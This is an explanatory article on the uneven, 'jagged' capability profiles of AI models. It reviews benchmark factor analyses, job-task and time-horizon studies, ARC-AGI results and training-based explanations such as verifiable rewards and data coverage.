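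Something like this probably did happen. On Krakauer's overall scale from 0 to 100, the models of the second period ranged from 0 (Llama 2 70B) to at least 58 (GPT-4), while two models from the last period, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, both scored 100. Saturated tests make the problem worse. Once the best models get nearly every school word problem right, the remaining differences between their scores come mostly from luck and badly written questions, so they won't correlate with differences on other benchmarks.

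A smaller decline has better support. On five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes this to developers trying different designs and training some models especially for code. That is plausible, but seven models are very few, and a narrower range of abilities could again contribute. In both periods, only one component was larger than chance would produce. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a growing pool, the first component's share on four benchmarks peaked at 95.5% and ended at 93.3%. The older models in the pool make this method less sensitive to changes among the newest ones, but the results show no sign of a collapse.

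Krakauer also removed the first component and looked for specialisation in what remained. Scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, as were scores on school word problems and programming, but most correlations between other benchmarks became negative. Krakauer concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others.

The negative signs are weak evidence for this, because the method produces them automatically. When the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, removing the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on another. This alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. A model that improved at everything, but most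 at mathematics, would seem to have traded away its other skills. The two pairs that remained positively correlated are more informative, since the method doesn't force any particular pair to be positive.

Newer data provide a better test of whether the general factor kept falling. By July 2026, almost every leading model could reason before answering, and Zhu still found one dominant component across 96 entries and 12 benchmarks. Zhu's figure of 79.4% can't be read as a continuation of Krakauer's results, because the benchmarks were different. Still, if the abilities of reasoning models had split into separate skills, a second component should have been easy to find.

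Zhu did find signs that a single number doesn't fully describe models' performance. Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from their scores on the other 11, using either one factor or three. Three factors predicted the economic benchmarks slightly better, reducing the average squared error by 0.037 on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. They also predicted the other eight better.

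Models have particular strengths beyond their overall level, but on this test those strengths add only a few percentage points to what an overall score can predict. This gain held for the simple linear methods that worked best but reversed for methods that use decision trees. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor, even though they look very different from exam questions.

### Weaknesses that all the models share

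Correlations between benchmark scores depend on differences between models, so they may not reveal a weakness that every model has. The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate test questions by the abilities they require, object that factor analysis will not identify an ability that all the models in a sample have, or that all of them lack, because it explains none of the differences between them.

The choice of benchmarks can also hide weaknesses. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it, so the 79.4% describes skills with text. It doesn't cover visual perception, which is the best-documented weakness in tests of easy tasks. Epoch included some visual tests, and two of them had sizeable weights on its second component.

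The number of factors also varies between studies. The ADeLe Team cites a study that found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and attributes the disagreements to changing sets of models and narrow sets of tests. The result also depends on the rule for deciding which factors to keep. Zhu describes an analysis of 60 models that found eight factors under a more lenient rule.

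The ADeLe Team goes further and says it is inconsistent to believe both that models have one to three underlying capabilities and that they are jagged. That claim is mistaken if jaggedness means uneven levels, because a single ability can produce a jagged profile, as in the clock-reading example.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* measured six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI. They had similar strengths and weaknesses, but some were more capable overall. The systems' average capability ranged from about 2.6 to 3.7 on the study's logarithmic scale. Scores varied much more between capabilities, with averages across the systems ranging from 0.3 for object permanence to 5.6 for memory of facts. A factor analysis would mainly describe the range of about 1 between systems and leave out the range of about 5 between capabilities.

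The systems' score profiles were similar in shape but not identical. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning and simulating actions and the next-best system scored 2.37, while differences in language and factual knowledge were small. The strongest models were therefore further ahead in some capabilities than in others. A single ability that affected every capability equally would not produce this pattern.

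The shape may also be partly due to the scoring. The researchers graded how much of each capability a question demanded, from 0 to 5, but a 3 for object permanence may not be as hard as a 3 for memory. If the object permanence questions were harder than others at the same grade, every system would look weak at them. The comparison between systems avoids this problem because they all faced the same questions. But it covers only six systems, several of them small or old, and the three weakest capabilities were also the hardest to distinguish with this method.

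### Adding people to the same scale

Comparing models with people reveals weaknesses that the models share. Most people score almost perfectly on VPCT, a set of simple visual puzzles that many models do poorly on. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, skilled people without specialist training get about 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while the best model gets about 95%. A single ability can't explain both results, because whoever had more of it should do better on both tests.

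In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI added nine groups of people to a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To keep a single axis, they had to drop eight benchmarks that people find easy. When they restored these benchmarks and allowed four axes, the new index predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a one-axis version did. The axes roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, science, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. The best models scored higher than every group of people in science, but human experts still did better on abstract puzzles.

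The details of the four axes are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the researchers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently. Frontier models had not taken any of the tests that define the question-answering axis, so their positions on it are mostly guesses.

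A single axis clearly can't describe both models and people, but models' skills can still improve together. On a graph of mathematics scores against visual puzzle scores, Company C's three models lie close to a single rising line. A person who is average at both would be at 50% and 50%, far from the line, so a second axis is needed to describe that person along with the models. Including people doesn't make the models less general in the sense of a general factor, since a better model is still better at both skills. The second axis reflects how uneven the models' skill levels are by human standards.

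## How the profile has changed from one model generation to the next

Models that do better on one skill tend to do better on most others, but this correlation doesn't show how much each skill improved from one model to the next. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer models on ordinary work, with 41 models, 6,648 job tasks and more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers.

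### Crashing waves and rising tides

The title describes two patterns that AI progress might follow. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks. In a rising tide, they improve gradually on a broad range of tasks. Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group, looked for these patterns.

1. They took 18,786 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in their jobs. GPT-4 judged whether a language model could save at least 10% of the time each task takes, and the researchers kept the 62.6% that passed. The results so far cover a little over half of these.
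2. GPT-5 wrote specific examples of each task, in about 150 words, with all the information a model would need.
3. Five of the 41 models answered each example in at most 700 words. Developers had released these models between June 2023 and August 2025.
4. Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that the example was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and rated the five answers from 1 to 9. The raters did not know that AI had written them.

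A rating of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits, and 60% of the answers met this standard. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

Mertens and colleagues then fitted a curve that relates success to task length, meaning the time a task takes a person:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × log₁₀(task length))))

Here a sets the height of the curve and b sets its slope. Across all models, b was −0.27, so a tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27. For a model with a 60% success rate, that is a drop of about 7 percentage points.

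Progress comes in waves when the curve of success rate against task length is steep. A model then succeeds at nearly all tasks below a certain length and fails at nearly all longer ones, so a slightly better model suddenly succeeds at tasks just past the old limit. Progress is like a tide when the curve is almost flat, because a better model then does slightly better at tasks of every length.

When Mertens and colleagues compared models from 2023 and 2024 with models from 2025, the two slopes were almost identical, at −0.27 and −0.28, but the newer models' curve was higher. The coefficients imply these success rates.

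| Time the task takes a person | Models from 2023 and 2024 | Models from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| 100 minutes | 56.2% | 65.0% |
| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 49.4% | 58.7% |

The newer models gained 8 or 9 points at every task length. Among frontier models alone, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

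Making a model larger had a less even effect. By the same kind of calculation, models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones by about 10 points on ten-minute tasks, but by only about 6 points on 1,000-minute tasks.

### What the job tasks leave out

These curves compare short tasks with long ones, while the argument from jaggedness is about differences between kinds of skill. Suppose newer models had improved a lot at management tasks and not at all at legal ones. If both kinds had a similar mix of short and long tasks, the average curve would still have moved up in parallel.

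The results for separate job families (O*NET's groups of related occupations) are more relevant to the argument. Success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair, counting only the parts of those jobs that a model can do in text. Mertens and colleagues also compared older and newer models on tasks that both had attempted, and found that most families improved by a similar amount. This is fairly direct evidence that gains arrive together, although different job families rely on some of the same skills. Most office jobs involve some writing, summarising and planning, so one improvement in writing could raise the score of every family.

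The range across families is also hard to interpret because workers rated tasks from their own occupations. Legal work may have the lowest score because models are worse at it, or because people who do legal work are stricter about what a manager would accept. Its score also comes from only 600 ratings of about 120 examples.

The screening matters more because it limited what the study could test. GPT-4 first removed tasks where it rated a language model as likely to be of little use, and GPT-5 then removed examples that required anything other than text. That left no images to inspect, no software to operate and no long exchanges with other people. The study also didn't test whether a model could remember what it had learned the week before. The best-documented weaknesses of current models, such as visual perception, therefore could not appear in the results. Mertens and colleagues say that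 their findings apply to work centred on text. Progress was broad within that area, but the researchers had chosen it because language models seemed suited to it.

In an interview with Murray in *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens also warned that nobody should read the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can automate today, because in practice the information a task requires may be incomplete or hard to assemble.

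The ratings could also make long tasks look easier than they are. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, graders preferred memos written with AI even when the memos recommended the wrong brand. Similarly, someone reading a 700-word answer to a task that would take a person two days may miss a mistake that would only become apparent later.

### Why software looks more like a wave

In software, success falls much faster as tasks get longer. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, uses an average fall in the log-odds of success of about 0.6 for each doubling of task length in its software and research tests. That is about 2 for each tenfold increase, compared with 0.27 for the job tasks. When Mertens and colleagues reanalysed data from METR's tests, they got 1.08 for each tenfold increase, which is still four times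 their figure for the job tasks.

If a model succeeds at half of its 100-minute tasks, a slope of −2 means it would succeed at 88% of ten-minute tasks and 12% of 1,000-minute tasks. With a slope of −0.27, those rates would be 57% and 43%.

Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap. Removing the shortest software tasks barely changed the slope. Workers' estimates of task length would have to be off by an implausible amount, typically a factor of 5.5, to explain the gap. They think a more likely reason is that software tasks often have a definite right answer, while many job tasks have several acceptable ones. Mistaken ratings could also contribute, since they flatten a curve, but by a rough calculation raters would have to get about a third of their verdicts wrong at random to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27.

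METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half of the time. On software and research tasks, this horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024. For the job tasks, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. It would be easy to conclude that the two kinds of work are improving at roughly the same pace, with the job tasks slightly ahead. But the doubling time is a ratio:

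doubling time in years = (fall in log-odds for each doubling of task length) / (rise in log-odds per year)

A flat curve makes the top number small, so even slow improvement produces a short doubling time. The other figures look very different.

| | Job tasks | Software and research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds for each doubling of task length | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| Rise in log-odds per year | 0.41 | 1.8 |
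| Doubling time | 2.7 months | 4 months |
| Time for success on one task to go from 10% to 90% | about 11 years | about 2.4 years |

Measured by success on a given task, models improved more than four times as fast at software as at the job tasks. The last row assumes that each trend continues. Mistaken ratings would shrink the measured yearly gain on the job tasks as well as the slope, so the true difference is probably smaller. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates because the doubling time depends so much on the slope. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if the fall per doubling is below 0.25 for most models, which would exclude the job tasks.

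Models improved at both kinds of work, but probably at different rates. This progress is moderately uneven, far from the case in which one skill improves while the others don't.

### Different horizons with similar growth

METR also compared time horizons across fields, which gets closer to comparing skills. It used published scores from existing benchmarks rather than running new experiments. It chose benchmarks for which it could estimate how long each task takes a person, then worked out the task length at which each model's success rate would fall to 50%.

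| | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web page | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured by a different method | about 20 months |

The second row is a good example of jaggedness. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, take people about two minutes. People completed about 73% of them, while the best systems of the time completed a little over 40%. The same generation of models could do software tasks that take a professional more than an hour.

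Yet the horizon for computer use was growing at a similar rate. If a horizon doubles every four months, a 50-fold gap equals a little under two years of progress, which is how far behind METR places computer use. Computer use was improving as the other skills had, but later, though someone who saw only the failures of 2025 might have concluded that models would continue to lack this skill. This is the combination in which all skills improve and the gaps between them remain, so it counts against the third step of the argument from jaggedness.

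But "similar" covers a wide range here. A horizon that doubles every two months grows about 4,000-fold in two years, while one that doubles every six months grows 16-fold. Two skills at opposite ends of that range would end up with very different horizons, even though both were growing exponentially.

The estimate for computer use is also rough. For tests that publish only an overall score, METR had to assume the same slope as for software, and the job tasks show how wrong that assumption can be. A quirk of one test could affect the estimate too, since the OSWorld paper traces 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR adds that it has data on too few fields with short horizons to know whether such fields catch up or stagnate. People may build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look more uniform than it is.

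Self-driving is the one field that clearly progressed more slowly, but Tesla's software is a separate system with its own training, so its slow progress does not show that a chatbot's skills improve independently of one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still reports similar exponential trends across fields, at very different levels. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

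### Ten abilities in GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI covers several abilities that the job tasks left out. The table gives the scores out of 10 for each of the definition's ten domains.

| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
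| Vision | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Seven domains improved and three did not. GPT-4 had four domains at zero, and GPT-5 scored between 4 and 7 on three of them, so most of the worst gaps narrowed a great deal. The profile as a whole still became slightly less even. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 to 3.1, because several skills pulled away from the ones that had not moved. (In the two-task Gemini example, the gap narrowed, but an example with two tasks has no room for a skill that gets left behind.)

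Some of these gains probably came from separate pieces of work. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) lists support for images and audio among GPT-5's main improvements. A developer has to add each deliberately, and a model that cannot accept audio will score zero on hearing however well it reasons. Khoja is also one of the researchers behind the definition.

Scores that stayed flat also did so for different reasons. Retrieval got 4 points both times partly because both models often make up facts. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on one test of this tendency, but Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often. The flat retrieval score therefore reflects OpenAI's models more than a limit on what AI could do in 2025. Storage didn't improve because current models stop learning once their training ends. Khoja and Hiscott think fixing this will take a breakthrough,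 but they expect ordinary engineering to close every other gap.

Progress was also uneven within single domains, such as vision. On a subset of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning from visual input, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. But on IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models were still only slightly better than chance. A single score for vision would not show these differences.

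The scores cover only two models, both from OpenAI, so they allow only one comparison. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no later scores in August 2026.

### One generation in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, provides a newer comparison. Its table lists scores for Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did better on all of the more than 30 capability tests with scores for both models, but the gains varied greatly in size, as this selection shows.

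| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 2.12 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 1.84 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 76.9% | 92.7% | 1.34 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 65.7% | 72.6% | 0.32 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 0.31 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.07 |
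| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.02 |

If one ability determined every score in the simple way described earlier, all the gains in log-odds would be equal. Moderately unequal gains would not be surprising, because real tests differ in how strongly they respond to ability and some contain faulty questions that limit scores. A hundredfold difference is harder to explain that way. Astra gained 42 points on one test of scientific work and less than half a point on another, which suggests that OpenAI improved some skills much more than others.

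The table is weaker evidence that nothing got worse, because OpenAI chose which tests to publish. But they included dozens of tests across mathematics, coding, science, computer use and long documents. So many simultaneous gains would be unlikely if progress usually came in one skill at a time.

### Two weak spots that narrowed quickly

ARC-AGI-2 consists of grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1, but harder. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it. By September 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 95.0% for its GPT-6 Astra and 90.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

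The gap on puzzles also seems to have closed before the gap on expert questions. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 84.6% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 a week after failing to reach 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. In that respect the model resembles most people, who also do better at puzzles than at questions written for specialists.

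Some of the models' original weakness on ARC-AGI puzzles may have been in seeing them rather than solving them. Khoja and Hiscott describe an experiment in which an engineer enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic, and models did much worse, though people would hardly notice the difference. If so, one improvement in perception could raise scores on many tests that seem to measure reasoning.

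The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the static grids with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People solved all 135 games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that no frontier model reached 1%, and that the best scored 0.37%. (A later revision of the results put the best model at about 0.5%.)

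Those numbers do not mean that models completed fewer than one level in a hundred. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

score for a level = (actions by a skilled human / actions by the AI)², up to a maximum of 1

The skilled human is the second-best of ten first-time players. The score for a level is the squared ratio of that person's actions to the model's, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Most people would also score below 100% on this scale. Squaring the ratio makes progress look more sudden. If a model went from five times the human's actions to 1.26 times, its score would rise from 4% to 63%.

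GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, about five months after the launch. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, frontier models tend either to fail to understand how a game works or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. The rise from below 1% is therefore probably due mostly to models understanding many more games, and only slightly to the squared scoring formula.

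The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes information between a test and a model. This harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write down. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with this second harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Press reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

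The choice of harness had already affected the older model, Sol. OpenAI found it strange that Sol could solve open problems in mathematics yet do so badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. Some of its apparent inability to learn new games therefore came from losing information between moves. That loss was a real handicap under the rules of the test, but it is poor evidence that learning a new game and doing mathematics are separate skills.

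In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series and describes AI as a lot of different skills, would consider any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 real progress towards AGI. Because he said this before the result, it carries more weight than an interpretation made afterwards. In September, ARC Prize accordingly called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

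Developers could have worked on this kind of game specifically, though, because ARC Prize had shown an early version in the summer of 2025 and some of the games are public. Such preparation can carry over poorly to other games. In early results, Claude Opus 4.6, using software hand-written for one familiar game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra was scored on games that ARC Prize does not publish, which rules out simple memorisation but not practice on similar games.

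It is also hard to tell whether the jump was a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because the test was less than six months old and there were no years of earlier progress to compare the jump with.

### How new benchmarks keep a gap in view

Designers usually replace a benchmark once models do well on it, and they build the next one from tasks that models still fail. ARC Prize says its series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so it needs new versions as models improve. For Humanity's Last Exam, the designers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). When the exam was released in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools.

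To illustrate the effect on the record, suppose people find 1,000 tasks easy, each new model fails half as many of them as the one before, and designers build a new benchmark from the tasks the latest model fails.

| | Easy tasks it fails | Its score on the new benchmark | The next model's score on that benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 500 | 0% | 50% |
| Model 2 | 250 | 0% | 50% |
| Model 3 | 125 | 0% | 50% |
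| Model 4 | 63 | 0% | about 50% |

Every benchmark starts at zero, and the next model gets about half of it right. The number of failures fell from 500 to 63, but the opening scores alone would show no progress towards human ability. The gain after each launch would look equally large, even though it covered fewer tasks each time.

Models' low first scores on a new test are therefore almost no evidence of how large the remaining gap is. They do prove that the gap exists, and test designers' continued success in finding failures is evidence of lasting unevenness. Finding out whether the unevenness is shrinking would require keeping the old tests in use alongside the new ones.

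Replacing a benchmark with a new version can also change what it measures. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 measured what ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* calls passive fluid intelligence, while ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model adapts to an unfamiliar environment. Scores fell from about 85% on one version to below 1% on the next because the new test was harder, measured something else, and had a stricter scoring rule, not because the models had lost any skill.

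Some replacement benchmarks also no longer compare models with ordinary people. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes CritPt, a set of 71 physics research problems on which the leading model, GPT-5.2, scored 11.5%. Most people would score about zero, so the low score reflects the difficulty of the problems rather than an odd weakness in the model. ARC Prize may be moving in this direction too, since it is considering how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself, neither of which is easy for people. In vision, however, designers can still find tasks that are easy for people and hard for the best models, such as those in Humanity's Sixth Sense.

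## Why training produces uneven skills and whether more training removes them

Test scores can show which skills lag behind, but not why. Most proposed explanations involve four causes in training. Training data cover some situations much better than others. Models imitate patterns without learning what the patterns are for. Automatic checks make some skills easier to train. And effort that goes into one skill may not be available for another. How long the unevenness is likely to last depends on its cause. For example, more data can fill gaps in coverage, but more training of the same kind will not help with a skill that nobody knows how to reward.

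### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

Outsiders rarely know what a frontier model trained on, so they can't trace its failures to a source. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on one game, the 15-puzzle. The puzzle has 15 numbered tiles and an empty square on a four-by-four grid, and the player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order.

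1. Bhatia invented a language with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop to mark a solved puzzle.
2. A sentence in this language begins with 16 symbols that describe the starting grid. Each later symbol gives the next tile to move, and a full stop ends the sentence.
3. A "teacher" algorithm solved a million randomly scrambled puzzles, which produced a million sentences.
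4. A GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, learned to predict the next symbol in these sentences. When it continues a sentence that contains only a starting grid, it is choosing moves.

The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new puzzles, nearly always with the same moves the teacher would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has over ten trillion possible arrangements and the model had trained on a million of them.

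Bhatia then gave the model a grid that was one move from being solved. The model made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a grid that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It was confident in its first mistakes, assigning them a probability of more than 97%.

The model failed because random grids are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training puzzles would probably include none. The grids the model failed on are even rarer, at about one in 250 billion.

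But the model had made the last move of a puzzle thousands of times, because every solution passes through a grid that is one move from the end. It handled these grids almost perfectly when it reached them through a long series of its own moves, and failed only when a puzzle started with one. A person who can finish a puzzle can do so in either case. In every training example, many moves followed the starting grid, and the model imitated that pattern even when there was nothing left to do.

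Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, gives a similar explanation for chatbots in Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here’s Why*. He says that when they get logic right, it only proves that their training data contained a lot of that logic. This claim is too strong if it means that models repeat answers they have seen, because Bhatia's model solved thousands of new puzzles. That model generalised well to grids like those in its training data and badly to others.

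If missing data caused the failure, adding easy grids to the training set should fix it. That would probably not make the model better at any other game, and someone would have to notice the gap first. Frontier models learn from far more varied material than one puzzle, so the demonstration shows how such gaps can arise but not how many a large model has.

### Gaps between the things a model knows

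In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans describes what happens when such gaps are scattered everywhere. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points on the line and estimates the answers in between from the nearest known point on each side. The true answers wander randomly between those points, so the estimates are unreliable far from them. If a task is at distance a from the known point on its left and distance b from the one on its right,

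expected squared error = (a × b) / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap, where it is 0.5 for a gap of length 2 and 2 for a gap of length 8. A user sees the tasks but not the known points, so two requests that look alike can get answers of very different quality.

Users' tasks fall disproportionately in the long gaps between known points. Gans compares the AI to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the journey on the long ones, so the average span under the walker's feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. When the known points fall at random, a typical task lies in a gap twice as long as the average gap, and the expected error is also twice what one would calculate from the average gap.

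The doubling appears only when someone averages over gaps, so it doesn't mean that users see twice as many errors as a benchmark records. Benchmarks average over questions, and if those questions were a fair sample of users' tasks, the score would already reflect the long gaps. A benchmark score is too high when its questions come mostly from well-covered areas, as questions from popular exams probably do.

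Users can also run into gaps less often than an average score suggests. Gans assumes that users pick tasks evenly along the line, but many people ask common questions, for which training text is plentiful. Users who can tell where the AI is reliable can also avoid the gaps. In Gans's model, these users always get some value from access to the AI, even when relying on it for everything would do more harm than good.

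In this model, scaling up means adding known points at random. If the number of points doubles, the spans of the bridge shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the journey on the long ones. Gans concludes that scaling raises overall reliability but doesn't change how it is distributed, so surprising failures can continue while benchmark scores rise.

That conclusion concerns the *relative* size of errors. Most users care whether an error is too big for their purposes, and errors that big quickly become rare. If a user can tolerate an error as large as the AI's original average, the model's formulas give these results.

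| Density of known points | Average error | Tasks where the error is too large |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 38% |
| Doubled | 0.5 | 12% |
| Quadrupled | 0.25 | 1% |

By Gans's measure, the AI in the bottom row is exactly as jagged as the one in the top row, but its user would rarely notice.

Adding points also never makes the AI worse at any task, and on average it helps equally all along the line. All skills rise while the gaps between them stay, so jaggedness of this kind would not support the argument that AI is a collection of separate skills. But this result depends on new knowledge arriving at random. A developer that added points only in mathematics would improve only the AI's mathematics. Gans doesn't try to reproduce any real system, so the model can't be used to tell whether developers add knowledge more randomly or more selectively.

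### Rewards that a computer can check

Complete data would not guarantee uniform skills, because a network also tends to learn only what its training target requires. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained very small networks on an artificial game whose boards have five slots, each with its own total. The networks had to predict what kind of board would come next, for which only the total in slot 1 mattered. A simple classifier could then recover slot 1's total from the networks' internal values about 97% of the time, but the other totals only 5% to 10% of the time.

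The networks' average error on the game was tiny, but their predicted probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points on some specially constructed sequences. The result comes from a single-author preprint from October 2026 with three training runs for each main condition, and nobody appears to have replicated it. Tsiokos leaves open whether the same would happen in larger systems.

For large models, the most discussed difference in training targets is between tasks whose answers can be checked automatically and tasks whose answers can't. In a review of 2025 reproduced by Willison (2025), Karpathy says reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards became a major new stage of training that year. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Models can learn this way to break a problem into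 smaller calculations and to go back when an approach isn't working.

In another post that Willison also quotes, Karpathy writes that a task suits this kind of training if the model can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each one. Mathematics and code meet all three conditions. For other tasks, developers have to rely on imitation, which Karpathy considers weaker, or hope that skills carry over from tasks they can check. In a fuller copy of the post on MarketNews, he says this difference drives the jagged frontier, and he expects creative and strategic work to lag.

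The broad pattern fits this explanation, since models have improved much faster at software than at a wide mix of job tasks, and software more often has a definite right answer. Karpathy's example of a neglected skill is humour. According to programmerraja's notes on his views in *AI insights*, he says that leading models still tell the joke about why scientists don't trust atoms, as they did three or four years ago. This is an anecdote, but it is consistent with the explanation because a program can't easily check whether a joke is funny.

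Clock reading fits Karpathy's explanation less well. A program can draw a clock showing any time, prompt a model to read it and check the answer, millions of times over. The task meets all of Karpathy's conditions, yet the best model in Stanford's 2026 AI Index read only about half of the clocks correctly. Verifiability determines which skills developers can train this way, but they might not train all of them.

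Karpathy has since added an economic explanation. In a 2026 post reproduced on traeai, he says revenue determines what the leading companies include in this stage of training. Chess may show how much that choice matters. jc-aiwiki's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, a set of notes on one of his talks, reports his claim that GPT-4 played much better chess than GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had added chess data to its training. OpenAI's own account would be better evidence than these notes.

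If this explanation is right, some gaps should last longer than others. Skills that a computer can check, such as reading clocks, should improve soon after a company decides they are worth training, while skills such as business strategy, which a computer can't check, need a new method. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have a "universal verifier" that would extend this training to every field, but The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reported that nothing concrete had come of the rumours as of April 2026.

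### Whether skills compete for a training budget

Even if developers could reward every skill, improving one might leave less training for the rest. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, turn this idea into a formal theory. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, and each step affects some skills more than others. Shu and Wei define a skill's share of a step as

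share = (size of the change in that skill) / (sum of the sizes of the changes in all skills)

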